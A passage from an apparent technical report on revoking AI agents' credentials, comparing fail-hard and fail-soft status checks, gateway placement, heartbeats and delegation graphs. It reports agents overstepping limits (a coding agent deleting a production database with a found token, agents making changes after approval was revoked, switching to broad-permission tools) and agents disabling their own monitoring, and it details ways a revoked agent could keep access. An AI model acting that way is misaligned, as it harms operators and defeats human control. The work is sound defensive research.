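| 1% | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.0006% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.16% | 0.40% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 0.81% | 1.20% | 1.24% |

If this explanation is right, agents that have been running for a while are rarely refused by mistake, and a parent agent could prevent most of the remaining false refusals by giving each new sub-agent a heartbeat along with its credential.

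The simulation also assumes that losses are independent. Real failures tend to cluster, as the measurements of certificate status servers showed, and a broken connection can lose every heartbeat for minutes. In a second simulation, agents passed heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of agents received none, however reliable the links were. Forwarding to five others removed the problem.

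### Where the guarantee fails

A later paper, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), accepts that heartbeats limit the exposure window under the protocol's "timing and key assumptions", but both kinds of assumption can fail.

The timing results include some small overruns. In a three-level stress test with a limit of eight seconds, the verifier first refused the lowest agent after 8.16 seconds. In another, 50 sub-agents took up to 9.04 seconds to lose access, though Deochake does not give the limit for that test. He counts both as passes. The test program may simply have made its next attempt shortly after the deadline, but he does not explain the overruns.

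Clock errors matter more. When the verifier's clock was 30 seconds slow, the exposure window grew from 40 seconds to 70. An uncorrected computer clock typically drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, so it would take more than two weeks to fall that far behind. A fast clock instead makes the verifier refuse legitimate agents.

A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats indefinitely. Verifiers cannot tell them from real ones, so someone has to tell every verifier to stop trusting the key, and that message can fail to arrive like any other revocation. Deochake proposes keeping the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of the computer that uses the key without revealing it. This makes the key hard to copy, but an attacker who controls the parent's software might still get the enclave to sign heartbeats until the operator shuts the machine down.

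Revoking a single sub-agent is also less certain than stopping them all. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that sub-agent. But the parent sends the same heartbeat to all the others, and the verifier's test does not check who was meant to receive it. A revoked sub-agent can therefore continue if a sibling gives it a copy.

The printed test has another gap, because it rejects old heartbeats but not ones dated in the future. The protocol includes an optional shutdown message, a heartbeat with the highest possible epoch number. Read literally, the test would let a misbehaving sub-agent present a signed shutdown message as a fresh heartbeat and keep its access indefinitely. Deochake reports that his software rejects future heartbeats, and anyone who builds a verifier from the paper should add that rule.

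Mixing tool servers that check heartbeats with older ones that don't creates a further risk. Deochake suggests giving OAuth tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat now limits how long a token can be used. But a tool server that checks only the signature and expiry time would accept a revoked agent's token for up to a day. Every tool server therefore needs the heartbeat check before the issuer lengthens token lifetimes.

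### The cost of tolerating missed heartbeats

With the recommended settings, a legitimate group of agents stops after at most 40 seconds without heartbeats, even if the cause is a network fault, a crash or a routine restart of the parent. The verifier cannot tell these from a revocation. Deochake calls such a stoppage "unacceptable for mission-critical workflows" and offers three remedies.

The first is to sign heartbeats in advance. With three extra heartbeats, sub-agents could continue for another 30 seconds, and false refusals in the simulation with 10% loss fell from 0.15% to 0.01%. But a parent cannot take back heartbeats it has already sent, so the exposure window also grows by 30 seconds, to 70. Deochake writes that the operator can still revoke the agents by changing the heartbeat key, but this requires contact with the verifiers.

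The parent would have to sign about 150 heartbeats in advance to cover a planned 25-minute disconnection. If the operator stopped the parent just after it sent them, its sub-agents could continue for about 25 minutes. This is close to failing soft for the whole disconnection, except that the sub-agents would have to stop when the last heartbeat expired.

The second remedy is a grace period, during which the verifier accepts heartbeats beyond their normal maximum age. A grace period of three epochs also raises the limit from 40 seconds to 70. The verifier always applies the grace period, whereas a parent can sign heartbeats in advance only when it expects to be disconnected.

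The third remedy is to send each heartbeat by two separate routes, which does not lengthen the exposure window. If each route independently loses 10% of heartbeats, both copies are lost 1% of the time, and false refusals in the simulation again fell to 0.01%. A second route does not help when the parent has crashed or when both routes rely on the same failed network.

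## Who can block the check

Langley's case against failing soft in browsers rests on the premise that an attacker who can use a stolen certificate can also block the revocation check. Whether the same is true for agents depends on where the verifier runs and who controls its connection to the status service.

### Langley's exception

Langley named one case in which the attacker probably can't block the check. Software companies sign their programs so that a computer can confirm who wrote them. Suppose a thief steals a company's signing key, signs a malicious program and emails it to a victim. Before running the program, the victim's computer sends a query to check whether the signing certificate has been revoked. The thief needed only an email address and probably has no control over the victim's network, so the query gets through and reveals the revocation. Langley therefore wrote on ImperialViolet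 that failing soft is "still valuable" for signed programs, because having to intercept the query too makes the attack much harder.

Someone who steals a token may well be unable to block the revocation check, because using the token doesn't require control of the network. A tool server checks the credential of whoever calls it, and a thief can call from anywhere. In this respect, a stolen token is more like a signed program than a website's certificate. A browser checks the certificate of the server it connects to, so an impostor has to get between the browser and the real site.

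Langley's other two objections to live checks apply only partly to tokens. One was that attackers can save a "good" reply from before the revocation and present it later. This can work where a verifier accepts a status list from the credential's holder, but not against introspection, where the reply comes straight from the issuer.

His other objection was that attackers who control a domain can keep getting new certificates. A thief with only an access token usually cannot renew it, but one who has taken over the agent's machine may also have the agent's refresh token. The thief can use that to get new access tokens until the issuer revokes the refresh token as well. Failing hard would not help, because the status service correctly reports each new token as valid.

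### A thief calling from elsewhere

Suppose a thief finds the software-maintenance agent's token in a log file and uses it from a computer at home to download the repository. The code-hosting service queries the issuer about the token. The thief is not on the route between their two data centres and controls neither of them. Once the operator revokes the token, a service that fails soft will refuse the thief at its next successful query.

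Failing hard adds protection during outages. This protection is worth more if the thief can cause an outage or take advantage of one.

A partial outage may be enough to let a thief keep using a revoked token. In the 16-host experiment by Liu, Yu and Zhang, half the gateways missed the revocation, and about half the revoked calls went through because the test program assigned each call to a fixed gateway. But a thief could try gateways until one accepted the token, then send all further calls there. A fault at one gateway in eight would then expose everything that gateway can reach.

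Resending the revocation does not help while the gateway is cut off. Liu, Yu and Zhang point out that no protocol can deliver new information to an unreachable gateway. The gateway has to fail hard by detecting that it has lost contact and then refusing tokens.

### A gateway on the agent's own machine

An operator can also run the gateway on the same computer as the agent. Anyone who takes control of that computer can then block the gateway's queries. CISA's *Russian State Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default MFA*, a 2022 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes intruders who cut a login check off from its server. The software failed open by default, which let them get past the check.

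Failing soft gives no protection against an attacker who blocks the revocation check. It still works for routine revocations, such as those made when a ticket is closed, if nobody is interfering with the check.

Failing hard helps if the attacker can block the gateway's traffic but cannot alter the gateway. An attacker with full control of the machine could change the gateway's settings, or copy its secrets and call the tools directly, so it would make no difference whether the gateway fails hard or soft.

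A gateway on the same machine as the agent is therefore only as secure as the barrier between them. *CapSeal* (2026) proposes a broker, a separate process that holds the secrets and makes calls for the agent, so the agent never sees a key. The design assumes the operating system correctly isolates the two processes. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt such barriers, citing cases of agents escaping from containers and virtual machines (software environments meant to confine a program), and of agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs.

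Airlock puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor, the program that enforces the rules, in another. The processor keeps each machine's memory private from the other and from the host, which is the main operating system. The agent's machine can reach the outside only through a network connection and a file system, and the supervisor controls both. An agent that takes over its entire virtual machine still cannot change the rules or read the credentials that the supervisor holds.

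The host can still "delay or suppress execution and I/O" (input and output). If the supervisor queried a status service, a malicious host could block the query, but it could not read the supervisor's memory or change its rules. Failing hard would therefore work, because the host could not overrule the supervisor's refusal of the agent. If the supervisor failed soft, the host could keep a revoked agent running by blocking queries.

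A host that can delay messages could also hold back a "valid" reply and deliver it after the operator has revoked the token. To guard against this, the supervisor should measure a reply's age from when it sent the query, not from when the reply arrived.

This protection slows the agent's connections. In a prototype on a development board, Abdollahi and colleagues found that throughput between agent and supervisor was 51–70% lower than when both ran in one virtual machine, though they expect little effect on typical agent tasks. They don't try to prevent denial of service, so a malicious host can still stop the agent.

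### A separate host that holds the secrets

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the gateway to another computer, which the agent has no credentials to enter. The gateway also stores the operator's policy and can store the API keys. The agent refers to a key by name, and the gateway inserts the real key only after approving the call.

An intruder who takes over the agent's machine can then do little to block the check, because the gateway makes it over a connection to the status service that the machine doesn't control. The intruder can disconnect the machine from the gateway, but the agent then loses access to every tool that needs a stored key. Failing soft should therefore work about as well as it does against a distant thief, with the same weakness during outages.

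An operator can avoid even this weakness by keeping the revocation records on the gateway. Kodathala's gateway has no remote policy service to block because it decides from its own policy database, in at most 0.03 milliseconds. He contrasts it with the Open Agent Passport, which evaluates each call against a policy in a cloud registry, typically takes 53 milliseconds, and fails hard. But if an operator runs several copies of the gateway, the copies must share a store for some records, and a copy can lose its connection to that store.

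The separation only works if the agent cannot get around the gateway. By default, aiAuthZ returns "allow" or "deny" and leaves the agent's software to carry out the call. An operator has to turn on the option that makes the gateway forward the call itself with a stored key. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools still enabled. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway, so no rule at the gateway could have stopped it.

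He offers three remedies. A program can scan the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, the operator can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, or the gateway can hold all the secrets. He considers the third the strongest, because a tool that bypasses the gateway has no key to use. None of the three helps if an attacker takes over the gateway's host.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for changes to production systems and treats a blocked check as an attack. Its list of threats includes an agent that tries to make a change while the broker is cut off from the revocation service.

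The service keeps a single number, called the revocation epoch. Each approval includes the number that was current when it was signed. To revoke approvals, the operator raises the number, and the broker then rejects any approval with the old one. At the stricter assurance levels, a broker that cannot get the current number rejects the request, as if the number had gone up. Using a single number keeps the check simple, but raising it to revoke one approval also cancels every other pending approval.

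The broker fetches the number every five seconds and treats it as valid for five seconds. In 1,000 simulated cases of lost contact, it refused every request once the stored number had expired. When the service was working, revocations took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. These times apply only to approvals that the broker has not yet acted on. If the broker has already obtained a temporary Amazon cloud credential, that credential lasts at least 15 minutes, although the broker's proxy uses it and the agent never receives it.

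For a broker on its own host, failing hard mainly guards against accidental outages and attackers who can reach the broker's network, because an agent confined to another machine would find it hard to isolate the broker. But losing contact for at most five seconds is enough to block every agent's changes. In He and Yu's design, human operators have a separate emergency route, with credentials that agents cannot use.

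### An agent that checks its own status

An agent's software can also check whether its own permission is still valid and stop if it isn't. This is useful for routine revocations, because a cooperative agent can finish its current step and leave the files in order when the engineer closes the ticket. If it fails hard, it will also pause when it loses contact with the status service.

The check does not stop a thief who uses the copied token from another computer, because the thief never runs the agent's software. A misbehaving agent could also skip the query or ignore the reply. If the check is in code that the model cannot change or avoid, it is a gateway on the agent's own machine and has the weaknesses described above. Interference can come from agents as well as outsiders. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine tasks, according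 to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

An operator therefore needs evidence from a source other than the agent. Zhu and Wang propose a system for confirming that a revocation has taken full effect, in which an agent's statement that it has stopped never counts as confirmation, and neither does a timeout or a run of failed retries.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, also aims to make revocation work without the agent's cooperation, by invalidating the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents. It cites NVIDIA Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the host computer. NVIDIA says that when an agent tries to leave its boundary, Sentry can quarantine it within milliseconds.

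An agent can safely carry evidence of its own status if a separate verifier checks that evidence. For example, a misbehaving agent that blocked its own heartbeats would only lose access sooner.

The table compares the four placements, with Airlock's protected virtual machine as a variant of the second.

| Placement | Who can cause silence | Does failing soft still protect? | What failing hard adds |
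|---|---|---|---|
| Thief elsewhere, remote service | Someone who attacks the status service or the remote service's network | Yes, except during outages | Refuses the thief during outages |
| Gateway on the agent's machine | Anyone who controls the machine, possibly the agent | Only if nobody interferes | Stops attackers who can block traffic but not alter the gateway |
| Same machine, gateway in a protected virtual machine | Whoever controls the host | Only if nobody interferes | Stops a host that blocks the check |
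| Gateway on a separate host, holding the secrets | Someone who attacks the status service or the gateway's network | Yes, except during outages | Refuses revoked agents during outages or if someone isolates the gateway |
| Agent checks itself | The agent, or anyone who controls it | Only if the agent cooperates | Makes a cooperative agent pause, but does not stop others |

### Attacks open to anyone

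A thief with no control over the verifier's network can still try to flood the status service with traffic. If verifiers fail soft, a successful flood lets the thief use a revoked token until the service recovers or the token expires. If they fail hard, the flood doesn't help the thief, but somebody who wants to disrupt the operator's business can stop every agent that depends on the service with the same attack.

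*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a control system for agents that blocks every action once the time since its last contact with a central authority exceeds a fixed limit. An outsider who keeps that connection down, for example by jamming the network, can therefore halt all the agents in the affected zone. The proposal accepts this risk and recommends several routes to the authority and backup servers in other regions.

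Token issuers should be easier to defend than certificate authorities were. An OCSP responder has to accept queries from browsers anywhere, whereas an introspection service answers only verifiers that prove their identity. It can also run on a private network, as the revocation service did in He and Yu's tests.

An attacker might still overload the issuer by sending made-up tokens to a public tool server. If the tokens are bare identifiers, the server has to query the issuer about each one. If they are signed, the server can reject forgeries itself and query the issuer only about tokens with a valid signature.

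Under fail soft, a thief who cannot cause an outage can still wait for one. A simple program could try a revoked token every minute and would succeed during the first outage, provided the token had not expired. Shorter token lifetimes give the thief less time to wait.

The verifier can also keep a record of tokens the issuer has reported inactive. A revoked access token does not normally become valid again, so the verifier can refuse a recorded token until it expires, even if the status service goes down. This stops a thief who keeps trying the token, but not one who first tries it during an outage.

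An attacker can trick some verifiers into using a weaker check by blocking the stronger one. Suppose a gateway normally queries the issuer but checks only the token's signature and expiry time when it gets no reply. This gateway fails soft, even if its designers think of the second check as a backup, and blocking the query is a downgrade attack. If the gateway makes a new query every minute and accepts 60-minute tokens, the attack extends the exposure window from one minute to 60.

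Chuat, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2021), in *F-PKI*, address a similar problem in a new certificate system. Domain owners can set stricter rules for their certificates, such as which authorities may issue them, and browsers can get those rules from a new kind of server. An attacker with a fraudulent certificate could block that server to hide the rules. Chuat and colleagues advise browsers that fail soft to keep the certificates they have already received, and the rules in them, until the certificates expire. This does not protect a browser that has never received the rules. For browsers that fail hard, the researchers recommend highly available servers with backups.

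A gateway that falls back to local checks should likewise keep its record of revoked tokens and refuse them throughout the outage. It could also set a maximum age for other tokens. If it accepted only tokens granted in the last five minutes, and the issuer checked permission before granting each one, no agent could continue for more than five minutes after a revocation. In the earlier example, the gateway would refuse the 09:30 token as soon as the outage began at 09:55. An agent that could still reach the issuer could get a new token and continue.

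## How an agent's action differs from opening a connection

A browser checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real website, while a tool checks a token to decide whether the caller may read or change something. If the status service does not respond, each must proceed or refuse without knowing whether the credential has been revoked, but the consequences of a wrong choice differ. The table lists the main differences and whether each supports failing hard or failing soft.

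| | Browser and certificate | Tool and agent's token | Which rule it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check decides | Whether the server is the real site | Whether the caller may read or change something | Fail hard |
| Harm from a wrong acceptance | Needs an impostor on the connection | Can follow at once, and may be irreversible | Fail hard |
| What one credential covers | Connections to named sites | Many actions of unequal harm | A different rule for each action |
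| Speed | A person opening pages | Often several calls a second | Fail hard |
| Reaction to a refusal | The person waits or gives up | The agent retries and may try another route | Fail soft, unless every other route also refuses |
| Person present | Usually | Often not | Neither, but a warning is no longer an option |
| Purpose of revocation | Usually routine, sometimes theft | Sometimes an order to stop | Fail hard |
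| Harm from a wrong refusal | A page does not open | Work may stop halfway | Fail soft |
| Status service | Hundreds of public responders | Often one private issuer | Lowers the cost of both |

### What a revoked agent can do

A revoked certificate endangers a user only if an impostor has got between the browser and the real site. Whoever presents a revoked token is either the agent whose access the operator withdrew or someone who copied its token, and a tool that accepts the token carries out the request at once.

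Some of an agent's requests directly cause irreversible effects, such as emailing a customer or deleting a file. Connecting to an impostor website can also do lasting harm, but less directly, for example by letting the site steal private messages. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls made through its API, and Claude judged only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. The estimate is rough, because Claude judged each call in isolation and could not always tell a real action from a test. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the share of irreversible calls may change as agents take on other work.

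A low average does not protect an operator whose token permits one of the dangerous actions. In 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single API call. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had used a token it found on a developer's machine. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, said the company had created the token only to add and remove custom web domains and did not know it could also delete storage volumes.

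Nobody had revoked the token, so a status check would have approved the call. But no single rule for what to do when a status check gets no answer would suit such a token. During an outage, an operator might risk a wrong domain setting, which can be fixed, but not the loss of the database.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the tool. Railway, the cloud provider that held the database, gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that deletions through its API took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway announced the same 48-hour window for the API in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The company also recovered the lost data, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a summary of the blog post. With that window, an operator could undo a deletion that a revoked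 agent made during a short outage.

### What an agent does after a refusal

An agent that is refused may retry within seconds, then look for another way to finish the task. This is a risk when an outage causes a verifier to refuse a valid token, because the agent may turn to a tool with broader permissions.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. The narrow tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2, one of the more careful models, did so in 53 tasks. It chose a broad tool first in five of these, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

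*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how working agent programs respond to ordinary faults such as missing files, denied permissions and rate limits. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent did something the researchers rated as medium or high risk, and in half of those runs it did not tell the user. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real case where an agent went from installing software for one project to attempting an installation with administrator rights within nine minutes. The computer's permissions blocked that attempt.

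None of this work tested a failed revocation check, but it suggests that refusing an agent at one tool achieves little if the agent can reach the same data through another. The wording of the refusal probably matters too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs a model as an agent, describes a fault in which a user presses "stop" and the model later receives a message that somebody denied its request. The guide proposes a separate, true message for each case, such as "did not run" or "did not finish". During an outage, a gateway could likewise report that it cannot check the agent's status and that the agent should wait. "Permission denied" would be misleading if the token is still valid, and might lead the agent to try another route.

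### Revocation as an order to stop

When a status check failed, Internet Explorer 10 could ask the user what to do, but an agent often has nobody to ask. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of tool calls overall, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, newcomers let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not stopped supervising. But a person who looks in occasionally may not be there to answer when a status reply is missing.

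A website whose certificate has been revoked normally gets a new one and keeps running. An operator who revokes an agent's token may want the agent to stop, but a verifier that fails soft lets it continue when the revocation check can't be completed. Even a short delay matters, since the workers in Deochake's shutdown experiment together made about four calls a second.

The operator may also have no better way to stop the agent. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls in six frameworks, the software packages that developers use to build agents. He began with what an operator would expect:

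- While a run is paused for approval, no action that needs approval takes place.
- A rejected action never takes place.
- After a pause, the agent does not repeat an action it has already completed.
- Once the operator has seen a run cancelled or timed out, it has no further effects.

An action counts as done once the tool can no longer undo it, for instance once it has handed over an email for delivery. None of the six frameworks met all these expectations. Five could require approval before an action, but in all five, pausing one action did not pause another that the agent had started in parallel, so the second action could finish before the operator had a chance to reject it.

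With live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. An action got through whenever the model planned its actions in the vulnerable pattern. On a set of more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw had no effect. Khan also confirmed that some actions took place after a cancellation or timeout.

In their November 2026 comparison of built-in controls, Abdollahi and colleagues list other gaps. CrewAI, one of the frameworks Khan tested, has limits on time and number of steps but no stop command. The Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents assign tasks to one another, can cancel only one task at a time, and according to its documentation, "success is not guaranteed". An operator who cannot rely on such controls may turn to revocation, which takes effect at the tool instead of inside the agent's software, and this is a strong reason for the tool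 to fail hard when it cannot check for revocation.

### Half-finished work

The best argument for failing soft is that a series of steps may be useful only if the agent completes them all. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's records to a new database. It copies the records, switches the website to the new database, then copies over the orders that arrived in the meantime. If the gateway can't reach its status service after the second step and fails hard, the new database will be missing those orders. Similarly, an agent refused at 16:55 may miss a 17:00 payment deadline if the service doesn't return until 17:20.

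Longer tasks are also more likely to run into a failure. If each status check fails independently with probability q, the chance that a task of n checks meets at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Chung and colleagues reported an average failure rate of 1.7% for certificate responders. At that rate, a task with 50 checks would have a 58% chance of meeting at least one failure if failures were independent. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%. Real failures come in clusters, so fewer tasks would meet one, but those tasks would lose more time.

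A company's private issuer can probably get close to the lower rate, since it often serves a few known verifiers over a network the company controls. At that rate, a verifier that fails soft seldom accepts an unchecked token, and one that fails hard seldom refuses a valid token. Both policies do less harm, so the lower rate doesn't settle which to choose.

Letting the agent finish is also not always better. If a planted instruction has taken over the agent, the operator may want to prevent the rest of the migration. An operator can reduce the conflict between stopping the agent and letting it finish by arranging the work so that an interruption does little harm, for example by keeping the website on the old database until everything else is ready.

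### Requests the agent has already submitted

Neither failing hard nor failing soft can stop a request that a tool has already accepted. In their survey of access control for agents, Zhou and Zhang explain that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has gone.

| Progress of the operation | What revocation does | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet submitted | Blocks it, if the verifier knows of the revocation | Nothing |
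| Submitted but not complete | Does not cancel it | Cancellation by the service doing the work |
| Timed out, outcome unknown | Blocks a retry | That service's record of what happened |
| Agent has read and stored data | Blocks further reads | Controls on how the agent uses its copy |
| Information has reached a recipient | Nothing | Revocation cannot recall it |

An agent's action is especially awkward to handle when its outcome is unknown. Suppose an agent has permission to buy one laptop, submits the order and gets no reply. If the operator then revokes its permission, the agent cannot order again, but the first order may have gone through. If the operator lets another agent buy one, the company may end up with two laptops. If the operator waits and the first order failed, the company gets none. The system should therefore record the order and treat the laptop as possibly bought until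 the shop confirms whether the order went through.

Many services guard against duplicates by giving each operation an identifier that stays the same when a program retries. Zhou and Zhang point out that this is less reliable with agents. After a timeout, an agent may revise its plan, split the order in two or use a different tool, and the service then treats the request as a new operation. A refund can sometimes make up for an extra purchase, but there is no equivalent remedy once information has reached the wrong person.

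Failing hard can prolong uncertainty about an order. If the agent needs a status check before it can ask the shop about the order, an outage blocks that question as well as any new purchase.

### Stopping a tree of agents

An agent's work may also continue in places that no longer check its token. Zhu and Wang give the example of a remote worker that has permission from two separate sources, A and B. Under A's permission, a task puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes its token and confirms that the local process has ended, the worker can still pick up the message and act on the reservation. Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but would also stop the work it is doing for B.

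Their protocol first retires the current version of A's permission, so that no agent can obtain new permissions from it. Each tool then adds a "fence", a rule that blocks any action relying on the retired version. The worker can continue only by switching to B's permission, and only with work that B's permission covers by itself. Once every tool has its fence and the records account for every message in transit, the system reports that A's authority has ended. If any evidence is missing, it reports the result as indeterminate.

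Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, using simulated services. In the two cases with cancellation alone, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but an action it had already scheduled still went ahead. The same happened when the issuer retired the permission but the tool had no fence. When the issuer retired the permission and the tool had a fence, the tool refused the action in both trials. It also refused after a restart, and when a process with outdated records tried again. These cases confirm that the protocol's logic works, but not that real providers would support it. If a provider offered no way to query, block or expire pending work, the result would be indeterminate.

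Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should stop when one delegation ends. They represent delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each agent that grants permission to the agent that receives it. An agent may continue as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, called a root. If G is the graph, e is the withdrawn delegation and reach(G) is the set of agents that a root can reach, then

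agents that should stop = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where the backslash means "except for". Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to a shared search agent, which delegates to a file reader. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, nobody below it should stop, because the path through the billing agent remains. A rule that revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation would wrongly stop both the search agent and the file reader. The opposite error occurs when a company revokes only the agents in its own records and misses one run by another company.

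To compare these rules, the researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a popular agent framework. They then withdrew delegations one at a time from the recorded graphs. In 320 cases, the receiving agent had a second source of authority. VERA kept the agent working in all of them, while the rule that revokes everything below a withdrawn delegation always stopped it. Of the 1,960 withdrawals, 880 should have stopped an agent at another company, and revocation limited to one company's records was incomplete in all 880.

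These scores do not show how often the errors would occur in practice, because the researchers chose the workflows and the scores follow almost directly from the definitions. Public code gives some idea of how common shared agents are. Of 47 workflow graphs extracted from 28 LangGraph applications, 31 had a step with more than one parent, though an arrow in these graphs does not always represent a grant of permission.

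If the scheduling and billing agents withdraw their delegations at the same time, the search agent should stop. A system that checks each withdrawal separately will treat the other delegation as still in place and let the search agent continue. In about 21% of cases in tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have stopped.

When one issuer's status service is down, the verifier can still accept the agent without failing soft if it can confirm a valid grant for the same action from another issuer. This does not work if the action needs both approvals. It is also unsuitable for a compromised agent, because the operator should withdraw all of that agent's permissions. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that broader revocation is appropriate in cases such as a stolen key.

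### Checking authority at the moment of effect

Even a successful check may be out of date by the time the tool acts. Suppose an agent gets approval for a deployment and prepares the software, and the owner then withdraws the approval. The software has not changed, so a service that checks only the files will install it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the service check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step, so that the approval cannot be withdrawn in between.

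He found 17 published security advisories about related faults in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concerned the same product, so the advisories do not show how common the problem is. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), which examines eight production agents, likewise concludes that a user's consent can still be exploited after the circumstances behind it have changed.

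Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, a service may make a change only if one complete justification holds at that moment:

- The grant is still in force.
- The facts it depended on are still true.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The request is exactly what the grant allows.
- Nobody has cancelled the part of the task that the request belongs to.

All of this evidence must belong to the same justification. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and is still in force. The ticket is now at version 8, which approval 4 covered until its owner revoked it. If a service checks separately for an approval in force and an approval that matches the current version, approval 3 will pass the first check and approval 4 the second, although no valid approval covers version 8. If a second complete justification exists, the service can use that instead, much as a VERA agent can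 continue under a second delegation.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would hold back on their own when an approval no longer applied. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change.

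| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some runs. The first column partly reflects the design, since the agent had no way to discover the change in 22 of the 36 runs. The other two columns are more informative. The three stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. An operator who wants a cooperative agent to stop should therefore notify it rather than expect it to check its status. Even then, a revocation can come after the agent's last message, so the service still has to check for revocation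 itself.

When the service did check, it refused every unauthorized change, but the agents often failed to recover. Each model could still have properly completed 42 of its refused or interrupted tasks, for example by obtaining up-to-date information. Depending on the model, the agents completed between 9 and 30 of these.

Another test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix two real bugs and publish the result. After the agent had read its approval to publish to production, the owner revoked it without telling the agent. Across GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the agent published to production in all 12 runs without a check on the approval and in none of the 12 runs with one. The instructions named a separately approved staging site (a place for testing releases) as a fallback. In the runs with the check, the agent published there 11 times and stopped once. Agents that look for another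 route after a refusal may therefore take a safe one if the operator provides it.

The timing of the check matters when separate services hold the approval and the data. In a further test, rereading the approval shortly before a change caught earlier revocations but missed every one that came between the check and the change. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit that the approval service issues for one exact change. The tool uses up the permit in the same step that makes the change.

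Revoking the original approval does not cancel a reservation, so a revoked change could still go through until the reservation expires. With a one-second lifetime and nearly synchronized clocks, that leaves a window of about a second. Very short lifetimes cause failures. When 16 workers on a desktop computer shared one client program, the median delay between receiving a permit and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost every 100-millisecond permit expired unused. With a separate program for each worker on cloud machines, more than 95% of changes to separate targets succeeded with the same 100-millisecond lifetime.

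The checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds. It fails hard, making no change when evidence is missing. Santos-Grueiro did not test an issuer outage, but a one-second reservation could cover a change for only about one second of an outage. An operator can avoid depending on the issuer by keeping the approvals in the same database as the data they protect, as providers often do with API keys.

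## What each rule costs

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud and Cloudflare each had an outage in a service that decides whether to allow customers' requests. Valid requests failed for two to three hours, and the two companies later changed their systems in different ways.

### Google and Cloudflare on 12 June 2025

Every request to a Google Cloud API passes through Service Control, a program that checks that the request is authorized and that the customer is within its quota, or usage limit. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full report on an outage in its status page *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google had added a quota check without code to handle errors. When a policy update with blank fields reached its databases, Service Control kept crashing and restarting in every region, and customers' requests returned 503 errors.

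Valid requests failed because Service Control had crashed, not because Google had chosen to fail hard, but the effect on customers was the same. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40 minutes. Google (2025) reports that bypassing the check brought most regions back within two hours. Recovery took longer in us-central1, a large region, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from.

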